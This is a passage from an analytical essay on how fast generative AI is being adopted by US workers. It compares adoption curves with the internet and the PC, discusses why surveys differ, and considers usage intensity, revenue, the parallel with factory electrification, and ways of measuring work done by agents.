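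The ceiling could be too high, since many jobs may never have much use for a chatbot. With a ceiling of 60% for all three technologies, r becomes 0.51 for AI, 0.46 for the internet and 0.17 for the PC. AI is then slightly ahead of the internet, and both are still far ahead of the PC. The pattern is similar for overall use. AI's r is 0.40 between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, compared with about 0.36 for the internet and 0.12 for the PC, using rounded shares from Bick and colleagues.

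The choice of data points matters more. If the AI calculation ends in August 2026, when 40.5% of workers used it, r falls to 0.16, which implies 28 years to go from 10% to 90%. If it starts from the low figure of late 2024 and ends in May 2026, r is 0.40. The internet figures are also uneven. Esposito and Zhang put internet use at 26% of workers in 2000 and 42% in both 2001 and 2003. The 16-point jump in one year, followed by two years without growth, may partly reflect a change in measurement. Between 1997 and 2003, the internet's r was only 0.22.

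If AI's recent slope is so similar to the internet's, its lead when counted from ChatGPT's release must come from earlier growth. Extending the AI curve backwards at an r of 0.29 would put 23% of American workers on generative AI in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out. That can't be right, so adoption must have climbed much faster in the first 21 months than at any time the RPS has recorded since. By August 2024, a third of workers were using AI. The internet took between five and six and a half years from 1995 to reach that share, judging by the figures for 2000 and 2001.

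Existing infrastructure seems to have let AI skip most of the slow early stretch of adoption, as Van den Bulte's results would suggest. The share of workers using AI took 1.75 years to rise from a third to 45%, while the internet's fitted curve covers the same distance in about a year and a half.

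## Whether a rising share of users means rapid change

Generative AI started faster among American workers than the internet did, and has since spread at about the same pace. That doesn't show whether work and daily life are changing as quickly. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they aren't. They compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to be profound but gradual, even if its capabilities keep improving fast.

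### Deployment is not diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor see four stages between a new capability and its effects on society. Developers train a model and then build it into a product. People then learn to use the product and adjust how they work. Finally, organisations and lawmakers change structures and rules, which often requires many parties to act together.

Deployment, the release of a capability in a product, completes only the second stage, and a company can now do it for hundreds of millions of people at once. How far the later stages have gone depends on how many people use the capability, for how long and for what. In an American Medical Association survey, for example, a majority of doctors said they used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023.

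Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Almost a year after these models arrived in ChatGPT, less than 1% of users used them on any given day. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched to the slower mode automatically when a question needed it, and use rose. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that month that the daily share had gone from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers.

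Narayanan and Kapoor consider this a success for patient product design, which fits their framework. But it also suggests that some barriers to diffusion are easier to remove than they look. Users didn't have to learn anything or change their habits, because the product automated the choice.

### The "100 million users" graph

A widely shared graph shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, far faster than other online services. Narayanan and Kapoor object that those services were held back at first. Instagram, Facebook and Twitter are not much use until other people join, Spotify was invitation-only, and Netflix launched with few titles and required a subscription. Most of the ChatGPT users in the graph were also just curious about a heavily publicised product. Threads, Meta's rival to Twitter, grew at least as fast but then proved somewhat disappointing. Above all, two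 months is too short for people to reorganise their work around a chatbot.

These are good objections to the graph. Narayanan and Kapoor add that growth slowed sharply afterwards, with ChatGPT apparently reaching only 200 million users a year later, but the slowdown didn't last. Epoch AI lists press reports of 110 million users in January 2024 and 500 million in April 2025. The counts may use different definitions, but more than fourfold growth in fifteen months suggests that ChatGPT had not run out of curious people to attract.

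Narayanan and Kapoor also explain why AI seems to spread so fast. In the 1990s, a family might wait for computer prices to fall, try the internet at work or at a friend's house, and then buy a slow connection when there were still few websites to visit, so they had years to learn. New AI capabilities reach everyone immediately, and people constantly have to decide whether to use them. They think this instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster but makes it feel dramatically faster.

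AI reached a third of workers much sooner than the internet did, so "slightly" is too weak a word for adoption. It may still be right for the slower changes inside organisations.

### From ever using AI to hours of work

Estimates of AI use in the US fall sharply as the measure gets stricter. The table combines survey results from the Pew Research Center report *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), the Gallup article *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp), and the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The last row is the RPS estimate of work hours, as TechInformed reported it.

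| What the figure counts | Population and date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Answers yes to "Do you ever use" an AI chatbot | US adults, February 2026 (Gottfried and colleagues) | 49% |
| Uses a chatbot at least about once a day | The same adults | 24% |
| Uses AI in their role at least a few times a year | Employed US adults, February 2026 (Kemp) | 50% |
| Uses AI in their role at least a few times a week | The same employees | 28% |
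| Uses AI in their role daily | The same employees | 13% |
| Uses AI in any business function | US firms, December 2025 to May 2026 (U.S. Census Bureau) | 17–20% |
| Time at work spent using AI | All US work hours, January–February 2026 (TechInformed) | 5.2% |

Gallup found that half of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only about one in eight use it every day.

The stricter measures are growing faster, though. Gallup's page of running results, *Artificial Intelligence*, shows that by August 2026, 53% of employees used AI at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily. Daily use had grown by almost a quarter in six months, compared with 6% for the broadest measure. Gallup's August figures also make it less likely that the RPS's recorded drop in work use that month was real.

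The other half of adults don't use chatbots, and lack of access doesn't explain why. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason, while 29% said they didn't know how to use chatbots.

### Why the surveys disagree

In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) compared three surveys from late 2025. The Census Bureau found that about 18% of firms used AI, while in the RPS 41% of workers did. In a survey of senior executives, firms employing 78% of the labour force had adopted AI.

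Allen thinks the largest cause is probably that the surveys use different samples and count different things. In a count of firms, a bakery with four employees counts as much as a bank with 40,000, and large firms use AI more. Weighting each firm by its number of employees raises the Census Bureau's figure from 18% to 32%, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026).

That is still below the 41% of workers who say they use AI. Even if everyone at the adopting firms used it, another 9% of workers would have to be using it at firms that report no use, assuming the two surveys cover similar workers. This is plausible, since an employee can use a chatbot without telling anyone.

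The executives' 78% is harder to explain. Like the 32%, it weights firms by number of employees, so the gap between the two can't come from the unit. Allen also mentions question framing, how substantial the reported use is, differences in what respondents know, and the wish to give a socially desirable answer as possible reasons. An executive may count a small pilot project that another respondent would ignore. The executives' figure was 54% when the question was about large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

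Changes in question wording also affect measured trends. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether firms used AI in "producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A firm that used AI only for marketing might have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one, so comparing figures from before and after the change would overstate growth.

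The 2026 AI Index from Stanford HAI reports 53% adoption, citing Bick and colleagues, but confusingly also ranks the United States 24th in the world at 28.3%. According to GeekWire's *AI's annual physical surfaces one big surprise*, the lower figure is the share of the population using generative AI in the second half of 2025. The RPS found that about 55% of adults under 65 used it in the same months.

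The 28.3% and the ranking match estimates that Microsoft published in January 2026. Microsoft bases its estimates on anonymised activity data from its own systems rather than on a survey, then adjusts for differences in device market share, internet access and population. This allows comparisons between many countries, but the adjustments have to account for any use that the data miss. The RPS is still the better source for comparing AI with the PC.

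### Widespread but shallow use

In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick and three colleagues describe AI use at work as "widespread but shallow". They showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation, and asked which ones they did and which ones AI regularly helped with. In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used AI. But the share of people doing a task who used AI for it was above half in fewer than 3% of tasks, and above 70% in none.

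Their simple model of the economy shows why the number of users is a poor measure of change:

percentage gain in output = Σ ωₜ × aₜ × gₜ

For each task t, ω is its share of all work, a is the share of workers doing the task who use AI for it, and g is how much more productive AI makes them. If a task makes up 10% of all work, half the people doing it use AI, and AI makes them 20% more productive, total output rises by 1%. A rising share of users increases a, but this adds little to output if the tasks are a small share of all work or AI barely helps with them. Better AI can also raise output without any new users, by increasing g.

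AI's capability alone doesn't determine adoption. Based on how much of their work AI could help with, the researchers would expect 54% of receptionists and 61% of medical secretaries to use it, but the actual shares were 8% and 17%. They suggest that confidentiality, compliance rules, standardised procedures and limited technical skills hold these workers back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes similar differences between sectors. Coding assistants became widespread among software developers within one to four years, while medical AI that matches doctors in research settings often needs another three to five years for approval, integration and training.

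Employees' accounts also suggest that AI has changed tasks more than organisations. Gallup found that in May 2026, 65% of employees at organisations with AI said it had improved their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there. Kemp adds that the gains mostly come from specific activities such as drafting and summarising, and that many organisations haven't redesigned their workflows around AI.

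### Electric motors in factories

The economic historian Paul David drew the standard historical parallel in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but by 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They took roughly two more decades to reach half.

Many factories that adopted electricity early replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power around the building. The bigger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Factories could then spread out on one floor, arrange machines in the order of the work, and stop one section without stopping the rest. But owners had little reason to scrap old plants that still worked, so much of this redesign didn't happen until the 1920s. David linked about half of that decade's acceleration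 in manufacturing productivity growth to the spread of electric motors.

A factory with one big electric motor and a house with a few electric lamps had both adopted electricity, but neither had changed much. Comin and Mestieri found the same pattern in poor countries, which now get new technologies sooner but lag further behind in using them intensively.

A company that gives its staff a chatbot but leaves its procedures alone is like the factory that installed a motor but kept its old belts. We can't use the factory to predict how long the redesign will take for AI, which seldom requires a new building. A more basic difference is that a motor can't redesign a factory. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), proponents of rapid diffusion expect highly capable AI to adapt to organisations and solve its own deployment problems. Narayanan and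 Kapoor reply that regulation and other external limits would remain, however capable AI becomes. Today's adoption figures can't settle this disagreement, because they measure the use of systems that mostly leave the reorganising to people.

### Tokens, revenue and hours

Some evidence suggests that people are using AI much more intensively. Epoch AI looked at tokens, the short units of text that language models process. Altman wrote in October 2024 that token volume across OpenAI's systems had grown fiftyfold since the previous November. ChatGPT's user numbers had grown 2.5 to 3 times, so tokens per user may have grown up to 20 times.

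Epoch cautions that longer answers from the models could explain part of the increase, and that Altman didn't specify which tokens OpenAI was counting. The total also seems to include tokens from other companies' software that runs on OpenAI's models without a person typing. An average can also rise a lot even if the typical user's usage doesn't change. Suppose 5% of users accounted for half of all tokens at the start. If their use rose 39-fold and everyone else's stayed the same, the average would still rise 20-fold. The estimate is good evidence that AI is doing more work, but weak evidence that most users rely on it more.

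Revenue is more convincing in one respect, because customers have to think AI is worth paying for. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd reports that superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By his count, the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Stanford HAI put the total at about $44 billion earlier in the year.

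US adoption rose by only a few percentage points over those months. Unless the number of users grew much faster abroad, much of the new revenue must have come from existing users starting to pay or paying more. That revenue could still have come from a small group of users. According to figures Epoch lists, only about 4% of ChatGPT users had a paid subscription in April 2025, down from over 5% in January 2024.

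Experiments described by Stanford HAI give better evidence about typical users. Researchers asked people how much money they would accept to give up generative AI for a month. In early 2026, the average was $125 but the median was only $11.40, so a minority of users got most of the value. A year earlier, the figures were $98 and $3.40. The median had more than tripled while the average rose by about a quarter, so ordinary users were catching up in relative terms.

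The share of US work hours in which people used AI also rose, from 4.1% in late 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* Over the same period, workers' estimates of the time AI saved them rose from 1.6% to 2.2% of all work hours. If they used the saved time productively, output would be about 2% higher than without AI, though people may not judge their own time savings well.

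The FRED Blog concludes that existing users are relying on AI more heavily, but most of the increase in AI-assisted hours comes from new users. The share of workers who had used AI in the previous week rose from about 28% to 39%. Dividing assisted hours by these shares implies that AI assisted about 15% of a user's working time at the start and 16% at the end. Bick and colleagues likewise found that weekly hours of AI use per user were flat at work and rose slightly outside work.

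Average use per user could stay flat even as individuals gradually use AI more, because newcomers probably start with light use. Workers who had used AI for at least six months used it for 0.4 more tasks than otherwise similar newer users. The researchers also found that using AI for some tasks seems to make workers more likely to use it for others, and for things outside work. If this is because people learn from experience, a rising share of users today should lead to deeper use later. Part of the pattern may be that enthusiasts start earlier and try more things, although the researchers used statistical methods to limit this problem.

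People seem to be using AI more often. Epoch was surprised to find little change in Pew's data between 2022 and 2024. But Gottfried and colleagues report that the share of adults who say they interact with AI at least several times a day grew from 27% in August 2024 to 36% in February 2026.

### Counting the work of agents

Hours spent using AI become a poor measure when people hand work to agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. For the RPS, Bick and colleagues ask people how many workdays they used AI and how long they spent "actively using" it, with answers ranging from less than 15 minutes to more than 4 hours a day. Someone who spends ten minutes instructing an agent that then works for five hours would choose the lowest answer.

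Counting users misses people who don't realise they are using AI, or don't think of it that way. Pew found that 60% of adults read AI summaries at the top of search results, while 49% use a chatbot. Counting tokens can overstate how much AI gets done, since an agent can process a huge amount of text while repeatedly failing at a task.

David's figures for factories suggest a better measure. They track the share of mechanical power that came from electric motors, rather than the number of workers who operated one. The equivalent for AI would be the share of tasks it completes to an acceptable standard, with the time people spend instructing and checking it counted separately. The person or company that delegates the work would still be the adopter.

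Such figures would be harder to collect than survey answers, because someone would have to judge whether the work was good enough. They are most urgently needed in software. In almost every business function, fewer than one in ten organisations had scaled up agents in 2025, according to Stanford HAI, but 24% of technology companies had done so in software engineering.
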